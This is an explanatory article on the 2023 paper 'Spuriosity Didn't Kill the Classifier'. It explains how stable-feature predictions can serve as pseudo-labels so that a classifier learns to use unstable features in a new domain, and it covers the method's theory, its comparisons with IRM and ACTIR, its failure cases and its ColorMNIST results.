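# "Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier": Using Spurious Features Safely with the Help of Invariant Predictions

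## Why classifiers discard unstable features, and the argument against it

In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a machine-learning paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Cian Eastwood, Shashank Singh and four co-authors claim that a classifier need not discard unstable features, whose relation to the correct answer changes from one setting to another. They argue that if the classifier also has stable features, whose relation to the answer stays the same, it can use predictions from them to learn how to use the unstable ones in a new setting, even without being given any correct answers there.

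A classifier is a program that predicts a label for an input, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a tissue scan. It learns from examples that people have labelled, which come from one or more domains. A domain is a setting that produces data, such as a hospital, a country or a wildlife camera. The test domain is the new setting where the classifier will have to work. It usually differs a bit from the earlier ones, and sometimes the difference makes the classifier fail. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. The network can easily score well on these photographs by classifying the landscape, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

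### ColorMNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a small artificial version of the problem, ColorMNIST, which later papers in this line of work reuse. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey. Digits 0–4 get the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1. A random quarter of the labels then flip, so even someone who reads every digit perfectly will match the label only 75% of the time. Last comes colour. Each digit turns red or green depending on its final label, and how closely colour follows the label varies by domain. Red goes with label 1, and green with label 0, 80% of the time in the first training domain and 90% in the second. In the test domain the figure is 10%. (Some later papers swap the two colours; nothing hangs on it.)

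A feature $X_S$ is stable if $P(Y \mid X_S)$, the probability of each label $Y$ given the feature, is the same in every domain. Shape is stable here, because a digit that looks like a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in every domain. Colour is an unstable feature, $X_U$, because $P(Y \mid X_U)$ depends on the domain. A red digit has label 1 with probability of about 0.8, 0.9 or 0.1 in the three domains. Much of the literature says "invariant" for stable and "spurious" for unstable. "Spurious" is slightly misleading, because colour in ColorMNIST is the best single predictor of the label within each domain, and this is not an accident of a small sample.

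Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all the training domains and picks the classifier with the lowest average error. Over the two training domains, colour is right about 85% of the time and shape 75%, so ERM relies on colour. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The optimisation worked, but ERM assumes that new data will resemble the pooled data, and the test data did not.

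Their remedy, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), makes use of the fact that the training data come in separate batches. It looks for a way of representing the input such that one and the same classifier, sitting on top of that representation, is the best possible in every training domain at once. Colour fails the test. The best probability to attach to "red" is 0.8 in the first domain and 0.9 in the second, and no single classifier can be optimal in both. Shape passes, since 0.75 is right in either. In practice the condition becomes a penalty on the training objective:

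$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, $\Phi$ is the whole network, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient term measures how much scaling the network's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in domain $e$. If it is zero in every training domain, the network's confidence suits them all equally well. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to accuracy. The IRM network scored 70.8% in training, worse than ERM, but 66.9% in the test domain, far better than ERM. A network trained only on grey digits scored 73.0% in the test domain, so IRM had learned to mostly ignore colour.

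### The argument for keeping colour

A classifier that uses only stable features is a stable predictor, and the best stable predictor on ColorMNIST reaches 75% accuracy. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* starts from the observation that ignoring unstable features gives up a good deal of accuracy.

An unstable relation still carries information. In the test domain, colour matches its training-time meaning only 10% of the time, so a rule that reverses that meaning is right 90% of the time. A two-valued clue is worthless when it is right half the time, but one that is right 10% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, provided you know which one you have.

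The best predictor within any one domain will therefore generally use the unstable features too. In the test domain, shape favours one label at odds of 3 to 1, and colour, read correctly, favours one at 9 to 1. The combined odds are 27 to 1 when the two agree, and 3 to 1 for colour's label when they disagree. So the best guess always follows colour, and is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone.

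How much colour helps depends on the domain, though. If colour matched its training-time meaning 60% of the time, for example, the best guess would follow shape whenever the two disagreed, and it would be right 75% of the time with or without colour. Colour would then only refine the predicted probabilities. It improves accuracy where that match rate is above 75% or below 25%, and nobody knows in advance whether the new domain is one of those.

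The main obstacle is that nobody knows the direction of the relationship between colour and label in the test domain. In the training data, red indicates 5–9. In the test domain it mostly indicates 0–4, which can't be inferred from the training data. A classifier that uses colour as it did in training gets 10% accuracy in the test domain, while one that reverses the relationship gets 90%. A few labelled digits from the test domain would be enough to determine the direction, but such labels are usually unavailable.

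Put like this, IRM's response confuses whether colour is reliable across domains with whether it is useful within one. Colour's relation to the label can change between domains, so a classifier that fixes how it uses colour during training risks failing in a new one. But this doesn't show that colour is useless once the classifier is deployed in a particular domain.

### The argument for discarding it

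The best argument for the stable predictor is a theorem in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015). Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues prove, for linear regression and then more generally, that predicting from the stable features alone minimises the largest error over all test domains where the stable relation still holds and everything else is free to change. In ColorMNIST, one such domain is where colour is unrelated to the label. No rule exceeds 75% accuracy there, so no rule can guarantee more than 75% across all domains. Using shape alone guarantees 75%, while any fixed rule that lets colour overrule shape, in either direction, does worse in some domain.

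When features take only two values, the error from relying on an unstable one is bounded, but Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where it has no bound. Let $X_1$ be a cause of the quantity $Y$, so that $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, and let $X_2$ be an effect of $Y$, so that $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$. Suppose $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in another, while the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1. Least squares on both features gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. If a new domain sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, the prediction is off by more than 900,000. Regression on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every domain and is unaffected by the change in $X_2$, and it is the only linear rule whose worst-case error stays finite.

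Discarding unstable features can improve average performance as well as worst-case performance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues work out a case in which the strength of an unstable feature varies randomly between domains. The stable predictor beats pooled training on both measures if that strength averages zero, and it still does better with a nonzero average once the variation is large enough.

The case for discarding unstable features assumes that the stable relation still holds in the test domain, which training data cannot confirm. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that anyone could prove anything interesting without some such assumption. The 2023 paper also relies on it, so the two sides don't disagree on this point.

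The theorem and *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* differ in whether they assume anything is known about the test domain. The theorem applies to predictors that must be fixed before any test data arrive. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that with examples from the test domain, labelled or unlabelled, one might not want to drop the remaining features. Bernhard Schölkopf co-authored both papers.

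The 2023 paper assumes access to a batch of unlabelled inputs from the test domain. This is often a modest assumption. A hospital about to install a classifier, for example, will typically have scans on file long before anyone has checked the classifier's answers on them. The theorem does not cover rules that can depend on this batch. Such a rule could rely on shape alone in the domain where colour is unrelated to the label, and so lose nothing in the worst case, while also using colour wherever it is informative, whichever way it correlates with the label.

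An unlabelled batch shows which colours go with which shapes, but this is enough to learn how colour relates to the label only under further assumptions. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) report in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that plain ERM frequently beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks, but that methods of adapting without labels can swap the labels when their assumptions fail.

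### Two earlier compromises

Eastwood had already tried a different way out. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, start from the complaint that training for the average domain is fragile and training for the worst one is too timid, since the worst hardly ever happens. They treat domains as random draws from some larger population. A predictor then has a whole distribution of losses, one for each domain it might meet, and quantile risk minimisation picks the predictor for which a chosen quantile of that distribution is lowest:

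$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e}\{R^e(f) \le t\} \ge \alpha$$

The goal is to find the predictor whose loss stays under the smallest possible threshold $t$ in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of domains. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 minimizes the loss in a typical domain, and setting it to 1 minimizes the loss in the worst domain. The threshold is a quantile of the losses across domains, which can only be estimated when there are few training domains. The method therefore smooths the observed losses into a curve whose tail extends past the worst loss seen.

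Adjusting $\alpha$ has roughly the intended effect. On a benchmark of molecules with tens of thousands of tiny domains, setting $\alpha$ to 0.99 cut the worst loss from ERM's 16.04 to 7.16, while the average loss rose from 0.051 to 0.053. On ColorMNIST, raising $\alpha$ evens out performance across domains until the model no longer uses colour. It then scores 71.4% in the test domain, close to the 72.1% of a network given only grey digits. This result depends on a warm-up of ordinary training, without which the model scores only 53.4%.

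The approach is still limited, because any value of $\alpha$ gives one fixed predictor that uses colour the same way in every environment. Changing $\alpha$ only changes how much the predictor relies on colour, and the safest setting gives the same result as IRM.

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, came much closer to what the 2023 paper wanted. Their method, ACTIR, keeps both kinds of feature but stores them apart. In domain $e$ the prediction is

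$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X)$$

where $g$ is the stable part, $h$ holds the unstable features, and $M^e$ is a simple linear map that says how to use them in that domain. The terms add up on the scale of log-odds. During training a penalty discourages $g$ and $h$ from carrying information about each other once the label is known, which helps to keep colour out of $g$. On arrival in a new domain, a few labelled examples are enough to adjust the linear layer that combines the features, and the features themselves stay as they are.

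Jiang and Veitch tested this on a version of ColorMNIST in which colour matched the label 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. ACTIR's test accuracy was 70.3% before it saw any labelled test examples and 85.3% after ten. With the same ten examples, IRM went from 60.0% to 60.2%, roughly as expected if its representation had already lost most of the colour. ACTIR went from 74.8% to 89.3% on a simpler synthetic dataset, where again the stable feature could give 75% accuracy and the unstable feature could give 90% if its predictions were reversed.

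So unstable features can be worth keeping, and a classifier can relearn how to use them from few labelled examples. But ACTIR assumes that the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms, and that domains differ only in some hidden factor that influences both the label and the unstable features. It also needs labels for those ten examples. Eastwood and colleagues aim to relax these assumptions and remove the labelling requirement by using the stable predictor's predictions on the unlabelled batch in place of the missing labels, even though at least a quarter of those predictions will be wrong on ColorMNIST.

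## How stable predictions teach the use of unstable features

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used in place of a true label during training. In the ColorMNIST test domain, the best stable predictor uses only shape and gives every digit either a 75% or a 25% chance of having label 1. A second classifier has to learn from these predictions how red and green relate to the label in that domain.

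Tuning the unstable term of a joint predictor on pseudo-labels, as ACTIR does on true labels, teaches the predictor nothing about colour. The stable term produced the pseudo-labels, so it already fits them as well as anything can, and the best unstable term is zero. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves this for cross-entropy, the standard training loss.

The alternative is to hide the shape and train a classifier to predict the pseudo-label from colour alone. Most red digits in the test domain have label 0, so 70% of them are shaped like 0–4, and the classifier will learn to associate red with 0. But separate training can't always work. The version of *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* submitted for review gives a counterexample in which two fair coins are flipped and the label is 1 if exactly one lands heads. The two coins together determine the label, but neither is informative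 alone. Even where separate training works, the colour classifier has learned to predict a noisy substitute for the label, so its probabilities will be inaccurate, and it isn't obvious how much weight to give them relative to shape.

### What the method assumes

The paper shows that separate training is enough under three conditions. Write $E$ for the domain. Stability ($Y \perp E \mid X_S$) means that the relation the predictor learned between shape and label still holds in the test domain. Informativeness ($X_S \not\perp Y \mid E$) means that shape predicts the label there, at least weakly. Complementarity ($X_S \perp X_U \mid Y, E$) means that shape and colour are independent within a domain once the label is known. ColorMNIST satisfies complementarity by construction, because colour depends on the digit only through its final label. Any link between shape and colour in the unlabelled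 batch must then run through the label, which makes the link usable.

The stable predictor must also be calibrated. For example, of the digits to which it gives a 75% probability of label 1, three quarters must have that label. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), whose method in *Beyond Invariance* also adjusts a classifier's probabilities to a new domain, found it important to add an explicit calibration step.

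Complementarity is an old idea. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified web pages using two sets of words, those on the page and those in links to it. They assumed that either set is enough to classify every page correctly, and that the two sets are independent given the page's class. Under these assumptions, they proved that a predictor only slightly better than chance, plus unlabelled pages, is enough to learn an arbitrarily accurate classifier, provided that this kind of classifier can be learned from randomly corrupted labels. In their experiment, adding unlabelled pages to 12 labelled ones cut the classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%.

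They add that the theorem can also be read as a reason to doubt the independence assumption, because under that assumption unlabelled pages alone narrow the possible classifications to four: the true one, its reverse, and the two that put every page in the same class. The same doubt applies to *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, but its method doesn't need either feature to be sufficient by itself, and it gets its initial predictor from other domains instead of from labelled examples in the same domain.

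### Correcting for wrong pseudo-labels

Let $p = \Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S]$ be the stable prediction for an example. The pseudo-label $\hat{Y}$ is a random draw, equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Many methods instead round $p$, so a prediction of 75% always becomes 1, but rounding can destroy all the information in the predictions. Suppose the stable predictor gives a third of patients a 40% chance of having a disease and everyone else a 10% chance. Rounding would label every patient healthy and erase the difference between the groups, which random draws preserve.

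Theorem 4.4 states that, for binary labels, under complementarity and informativeness, the stable predictions and the joint distribution of the stable and unstable features determine how the label depends on both features together. Neither the predictions nor the joint distribution requires labels from the test domain. Without such assumptions, this kind of reconstruction, which probability theorists call a marginal problem, generally has no unique answer.

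The theorem uses the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on each class, $\epsilon_0 = \Pr[\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=0]$ and $\epsilon_1 = \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1]$. Start with the probability that a digit of a given colour gets pseudo-label 1, and split it by true label:

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U] = \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, X_U]\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] + \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, X_U]\Pr[Y=0 \mid X_U]$$

The pseudo-label depends only on shape, so by complementarity colour makes no difference to it once you know the true label. That lets you drop $X_U$ from the factors involving $\hat{Y}$ on the right, which leaves $\epsilon_1$ and $1-\epsilon_0$:

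$$\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U] = \epsilon_1 \Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] + (1-\epsilon_0)\big(1-\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U]\big)$$

Collecting terms gives

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U] = (\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1)\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] + 1-\epsilon_0$$

and solving for the quantity you want gives the bias correction:

$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

Measuring $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ sounds as if it would take true labels, but a calibrated predictor makes them unnecessary. For a given shape, the true label and the pseudo-label behave like two separate flips of the same biased coin, so both equal 1 with probability $p^2$. Averaging over the test domain,

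$$\epsilon_1 = \frac{\Pr[Y=1, \hat{Y}=1]}{\Pr[Y=1]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}, \qquad \epsilon_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]}$$

On ColorMNIST, $p$ is 0.75 for about half the digits and 0.25 for the rest, so $\epsilon_1 = 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625$, and $\epsilon_0$ is the same. Both are lower than shape's 75% accuracy because the random draw adds errors. A red digit in the test domain has label 1 with probability 0.1, but a colour classifier trained on pseudo-labels will output $0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.375 = 0.4$. The correction recovers the true probability, $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$.

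The formula only works if $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1$ exceeds 1. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) discuss the same threshold for learning from noisy labels in general in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. They point out that without it, you could swap the two classes, adjust the noise rates to match, and get the same data, so you couldn't tell which class was which. Calibrated pseudo-labels meet the condition whenever the stable prediction is informative, because $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1$ equals the variance of $p$ divided by the variance of $Y$, which is positive if the prediction varies at all. The pseudo-labels can even be wrong most of the time on one class, as in the disease example, where $\epsilon_1$ is only 0.3 but $\epsilon_0$ is 0.825.

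### Weighing colour against shape

The last part of Theorem 4.4 is a rule for combining the two predictions. By Bayes' rule and complementarity, the odds of label 1 given both features are the odds given shape, times the odds given colour, divided by the odds before seeing either. On the log-odds scale, where a probability $q$ becomes $\mathrm{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, this is a sum:

$$\mathrm{logit}\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U] = \mathrm{logit}\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S] + \mathrm{logit}\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] - \mathrm{logit}\Pr[Y=1]$$

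Without the subtraction, the rule would count the base rate twice. If 80% of cases are positive and neither feature is informative, both predictions are 80%, and adding their log-odds would give 94%. Subtracting the log-odds of the base rate brings this back to 80%. The two labels in ColorMNIST are about equally common, so the last term is close to zero.

The correction raises the joint predictor's accuracy from 75% to 90%. Shape has a weight of 1.10 in log-odds, from odds of 3 to 1. Before correction, colour has a weight of 0.41, so the joint predictor follows shape whenever the two disagree and is no more accurate than shape alone. After correction, colour has a weight of 2.20, so the predictor follows colour instead.

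Colour alone favours the same label with or without the correction, since 40% and 10% are both below half. Blanchard and colleagues show that noisy labels lead to the same best decisions as clean ones when the two classes are equally common, but can lead to different ones when they are not. In the disease example, a symptom that indicates a 90% chance of disease would appear to indicate a 29% chance before correction, and a classifier using the uncorrected figure would predict no disease.

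In domains where colour agrees with the label between 25% and 75% of the time, and so can't improve accuracy, the corrected weight on colour is too small to change the prediction made from shape. At 50% the weight is zero. With enough data, the joint predictor is as accurate as shape alone in the domain where colour is useless.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Algorithm 1 applies these formulas to a finite batch of unlabelled examples:

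1. Compute the stable prediction $p$ for each example and use it directly as a "soft" pseudo-label. This gives the same averages as random draws, with less noise.
2. Add up the soft pseudo-labels to estimate how many examples have label 1.
3. Estimate $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ from the same predictions.
4. Train a classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
5. Apply the bias correction to its output, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
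6. Add the stable and unstable log-odds, subtract those of the estimated base rate, and convert the result back to a probability.

With more than two classes, $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ become a matrix of how often each true class receives each pseudo-label, and the correction inverts that matrix.

Theorem 4.6 guarantees that this works in the limit. It assumes that the three conditions hold, that the stable predictor gives $\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S]$ exactly, and that the classifier in step 4 converges to the true probability of the pseudo-label as the batch grows. The output then converges to $\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_S, X_U]$, and no classifier using these features can do better. Many earlier error bounds for new domains include a term for the distance between training and test domains, which more data from each domain can't shrink. Theorem 4.6 has no such term, and colour can relate to the label in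 a way unlike any seen in training.

The theorem doesn't bound the error for a batch of a given size, and a weak stable predictor needs a much larger batch. Suppose shape were right only 55% of the time. The uncorrected probabilities for red and green would be 49.6% and 50.4%. The correction would still change them to 10% and 90%, but telling 49.6% from 50.4% takes a large sample of digits. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives the statistical efficiency of pseudo-labels, relative to true labels, as $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1$. By that measure, one true label is worth about four pseudo-labels from the 75% predictor and about a hundred from the 55% one.

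### Where it breaks

Complementarity is not just a convenience of the proof. Example A.1 in the paper's appendix again uses two fair coins, $X_S$ and $X_U$, each 0 or 1, and two possible labels:

$$Y_1 = X_S \cdot X_U, \qquad Y_2 = X_S \cdot (1 - X_U)$$

Both labels are always 0 when $X_S = 0$ and have a 50% chance of being 1 when $X_S = 1$, so they have the same stable predictor. The unlabelled batch is also the same for both. But when $X_U = 1$, the first label is 1 half the time and the second is never 1. No method can determine which label it is predicting from the stable predictor and the unlabelled batch alone, so anyone who drops complementarity must replace it with another assumption.

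Algorithm 1 would do no harm in this example, because it would find no link between the coins, give $X_U$ no weight and return the stable predictions unchanged.

The algorithm can do worse on a version of ColorMNIST where colour follows shape directly, with 80% of the 5–9 shapes red and 80% of the 0–4 shapes green, whatever the label. Colour then adds no information about the label once the shape is known. Red digits get pseudo-label 1 65% of the time, and the correction turns this into 110%, which the algorithm cuts to 100%. The joint predictor now follows colour with complete certainty and is right 65% of the time, ten points worse than shape alone. Under complementarity, no colour could get pseudo-label 1 more than 62.5% of the time, sampling error aside, so the 65% is a warning sign here, though the coin example gives none.

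An appendix to *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues that the correction should usually help even without complementarity, by bringing the unstable classifier's decisions closer to the best possible ones. The paper offers this as intuition, not proof, and the argument covers only which label each colour favours, not how strongly. In the example above, red correctly favours label 1 with or without the correction, but the correction gives colour enough weight to overrule shape. Uncorrected, colour would have had log-odds of 0.62, which is too little to do so.

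Stability can also fail, for example when the class balance changes and the stable feature is an effect of the label. Suppose half of a population is ill and a symptom implies a 75% chance of disease. If 80% are ill instead, the odds of disease before seeing the symptom rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the odds after seeing it rise from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1, so the prediction should become 92%. For someone without the symptom, the prediction should rise from 25% to 57%, which reverses the diagnosis. Sun and colleagues make the same point about medical tests, where a disease can still be unlikely after a positive result if it is rare enough.

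Algorithm 1 cannot detect such a change. If the symptom is present in 75% of ill people and 25% of healthy ones, the share of ill people estimated from the old predictions would be 57.5%, when the true share is 80%. This problem does not arise in ColorMNIST, because the label is generated from the digit's shape. A batch with more 7s has more labels equal to 1, but each 7 still has a 75% chance of having that label.

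Proposition D.2 identifies the causal structures that satisfy all three conditions. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that neither the features nor the label influence the domain, and that the unstable features are in fact unstable and add information about the label to what the stable ones provide. Under these assumptions, the unstable features must be effects of the label. The stable features can be causes of the label, effects of the label that the domain doesn't alter, or other causes of those effects.

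A second cause of the label can't serve as the unstable feature, because two causes become informative about each other once you know the outcome, as the coins in Example A.1 do. The domain also can't change how common the label is, except through its stable causes. These restrictions still allow ACTIR's setting, where both kinds of feature are effects of the label, and the one where the stable feature is a cause and the unstable one an effect, as in ColorMNIST.

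The unstable feature doesn't have to appear in the training data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives the example of a diabetes predictor based on age and genetics. If a new hospital is the first to record glucose levels, which are an effect of the disease, a classifier could learn to use them from the predictor's pseudo-labels.

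## Training the model, and what the experiments found

Algorithm 1 starts from a stable predictor and two separate sets of features. With images, a network first has to extract these from the pixels. The full method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, training included, is called Stable Feature Boosting (SFB). It trains on labelled data from several domains with this objective:

$$\min_{\Phi_S,\Phi_U,h_S,h_U^e} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(h_S \circ \Phi_S) + R^e\big(C(h_S \circ \Phi_S,\, h_U^e \circ \Phi_U)\big) + \lambda_S P_{\text{Stability}} + \lambda_C P_{\text{CondIndep}} \Big]$$

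Here $\Phi_S$ and $\Phi_U$ extract the stable and unstable features, and in practice they are two parts of one shared network's output. All domains share the stable classifier $h_S$, while each training domain $e$ has its own linear classifier $h_U^e$ for the unstable features. $C$ combines the two predictions by adding their log-odds.

The first term is the loss of the stable predictions. The second is the loss of the joint predictions, and it is the only term that trains $\Phi_U$ to contain anything useful. The third penalises instability, to keep colour out of $\Phi_S$. The main experiments use IRM's penalty for this term, but other penalties would also work.

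The last term penalises dependence between the two sets of features once the label is known. Suppose $\Phi_U$ on ColorMNIST contained a copy of the shape as well as the colour. The classifier trained on pseudo-labels would then reproduce the stable predictions from the copy. The bias correction would turn 75% into 150%, which the algorithm caps at 100%, and the joint predictor would predict from shape alone, with complete certainty.

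Conditional independence is hard to measure, so SFB borrows a cheaper penalty from Jiang and Veitch, which is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,(B - \mathbb{E}[B \mid Y])\big] = 0$$

for features $A$ and $B$. The left side is the covariance of $A$ and $B$ within each class, averaged over classes. Independent features pass this test, but so do some dependent ones, for example if a positive covariance in one class cancels a negative one in the other.

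### Calibration

After training, SFB calibrates the stable predictor by temperature scaling, which divides all its log-odds by one number. The authors choose the number that brings predicted probabilities closest to observed frequencies on labelled data from the training or validation domains, so they must assume it also suits the test domain. Algorithm 1 then trains a new unstable classifier in the test domain.

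This step can determine whether using colour improves accuracy. Suppose the shape predictor on ColorMNIST is right 75% of the time but assigns 90% probability to its predictions. In the test domain, the correction would then give a red digit a 25% chance of having label 1, when the true figure is 10%. The combined classifier would weigh colour at odds of 3 to 1 and shape at 9 to 1, so it would follow shape whenever the two disagreed, and accuracy would stay at 75%.

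Underconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose the same predictor assigns only 60% probability to its predictions, and colour indicates the same label as in training 60% of the time. The correction gives colour odds of 3 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for shape, so the joint predictor follows colour and accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

### ColorMNIST

The experiments date from 2023 and use small networks. The ColorMNIST network has two hidden layers of 390 units and trains for 400 steps with ERM, then 200 more with the stability penalty. In the usual test domain, where colour matches its training-time meaning 10% of the time, ERM scored 27.9% and IRM 69.7%. SFB scored 70.6% before adaptation and 88.1% after it. A network trained on labelled digits from the test domain scored 89.9%, so SFB came within two points without using labels to adapt.

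The authors also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. Adaptation with neither the correction nor calibration reached 78.0%. Adding the correction raised this to 83.4%, and then calibrating the stable predictor raised it to 84.9%. Also calibrating the unstable classifier to the pseudo-labels gave 84.4%. These are averages over three runs with standard errors of two to three points, so the smaller differences could be noise.

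In the idealised calculation, adaptation without the correction gains nothing. The observed gain from 70.6% to 78.0% probably comes from digits whose shape is ambiguous to the network, where even a small weight on colour can determine the prediction.

The rest of the improvement comes from repeating the adaptation. After one round, the joint predictions should be more accurate than the stable ones, so SFB can use them as new pseudo-labels and adapt again. Accuracy rose to 87.4% after two rounds, 88.1% after three and 88.7% after five. But the new pseudo-labels depend on colour as well as shape, which invalidates the step in the proof that uses complementarity. As the paper acknowledges, Theorem 4.6 then no longer applies. Using true labels to adapt the unstable classifier gave 89.0%, so there was little left to gain.

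A more demanding comparison varies how often colour indicates the same class as it did in training. It also includes plain pseudo-labelling, where a trained IRM network updates all its layers on its own predictions, without separating shape from colour or correcting for errors. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column shows the ideal accuracy for a classifier that uses shape and colour perfectly, and SFB's 90.5% exceeds it only because of sampling error.

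| Colour matches | ERM | IRM | IRM with pseudo-labels | SFB | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90 |
| 70% | 70.6 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 71.0 | 75 |
| 60% | 61.4 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 75 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 | 75 |
| 40% | 43.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 75 |
| 30% | 34.7 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 71.2 | 75 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 | 90 |

(ERM's 16.4% in the last row is for the same kind of domain as the 27.9% above. The two sets of results differ on ERM but agree closely on IRM and SFB.)

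Plain pseudo-labelling reaches 87.2% when colour is mostly reversed, which contradicts the claim in "Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier" that only SFB can exploit colour here without labels. SFB's clearer advantage is in the middle of the table, where colour can't improve accuracy. Plain pseudo-labelling drops to about 63% there, more than six points below the IRM network it started from, while SFB stays between 68% and 71%. At worst, SFB is 1.7 points below IRM, so its adaptation does little harm on this dataset.

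Pseudo-labelling also depends heavily on the model that supplies the labels. When an ERM network was trained on its own predictions in the same way, its accuracy on data where the link between colour and label was mostly reversed fell from 16.4% to 9.9%, as it followed the original link more consistently. Updating only the last layer of the IRM network had almost no effect, presumably because little colour information reached that layer.

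ColorMNIST is a lenient test in two ways. First, "Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier" chose the strength of the stability penalty by checking accuracy on labelled digits from the test domain. It did the same for the competing methods, as earlier papers had, and calls this far from ideal. Only the adaptation settings were chosen using the training domains. Second, it set the weight of the complementarity penalty, $\lambda_C$, to zero because shape and colour already satisfy the condition, so the experiment did not test whether the penalty can teach a network complementary features.

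### Two synthetic datasets

The synthetic experiments use two numbers as input, so the model doesn't have to extract features from images. In the anti-causal dataset, $X_S$ matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. $X_U$ matches it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains, but 10% in the test domain. The two features' errors are independent, so complementarity holds. SFB scored 74.7% before adaptation and 89.2% after. ACTIR needed ten labelled examples to reach almost the same score, and IRM reached only 74.9% with plain pseudo-labelling.

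The other dataset, CE-DD, comes from an appendix in which Jiang and Veitch show how ACTIR can fail. It is a cause-effect dataset with a direct dependence between the features, which violates complementarity. $X_S$ is a fair coin, and the label is its opposite 75% of the time. The unstable feature is

$$X_U = Y \oplus N \oplus X_S$$

where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The noise $N$ is 1 with probability 0.95 and 0.8 in the training domains and 0.1 in the test domain. ACTIR scored 43.5% before seeing any test labels, but SFB rose from 74.9% to 88.6%, almost as if nothing were wrong.

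The paper offers two possible explanations: complementarity may be only weakly violated in the test domain, or SFB may need only some weaker, unidentified condition. The first doesn't fit the raw inputs, because $X_U$ and $X_S$ are strongly dependent within each class. In the test domain, $X_U$ equals $X_S$ 90% of the time when the label is 0 and differs from it 90% of the time when the label is 1.

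But the network may not have used $X_U$ in its raw form. Let $M = Y \oplus X_S$, which is 1 with probability 0.75 whichever way the coin $X_S$ lands. Then

$$X_U = M \oplus N, \qquad Y = M \oplus X_S, \qquad X_S \oplus X_U = Y \oplus N$$

The label is $M$ scrambled by an independent fair coin, so raw $X_U$ carries no information about the label. $X_U$ is also independent of $X_S$, so Algorithm 1 would find no link between $X_U$ and the pseudo-labels and leave accuracy at about 75%.

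The combination $X_S \oplus X_U$ matches the label 90% of the time in the test domain. Its errors depend only on $N$, while those of $X_S$ depend only on $M$, so the two are independent given the label. If you replace $X_U$ with this combination, complementarity holds exactly, and CE-DD has the same structure as the anti-causal dataset.

A network that sees both inputs can learn this combination, and ERM's 11.6% accuracy in the test domain suggests that it did. Following the combination the wrong way gives 10% there, and any other rule based on the two inputs gives at least 17.5%, so most of the 100 ERM runs must have learned it.

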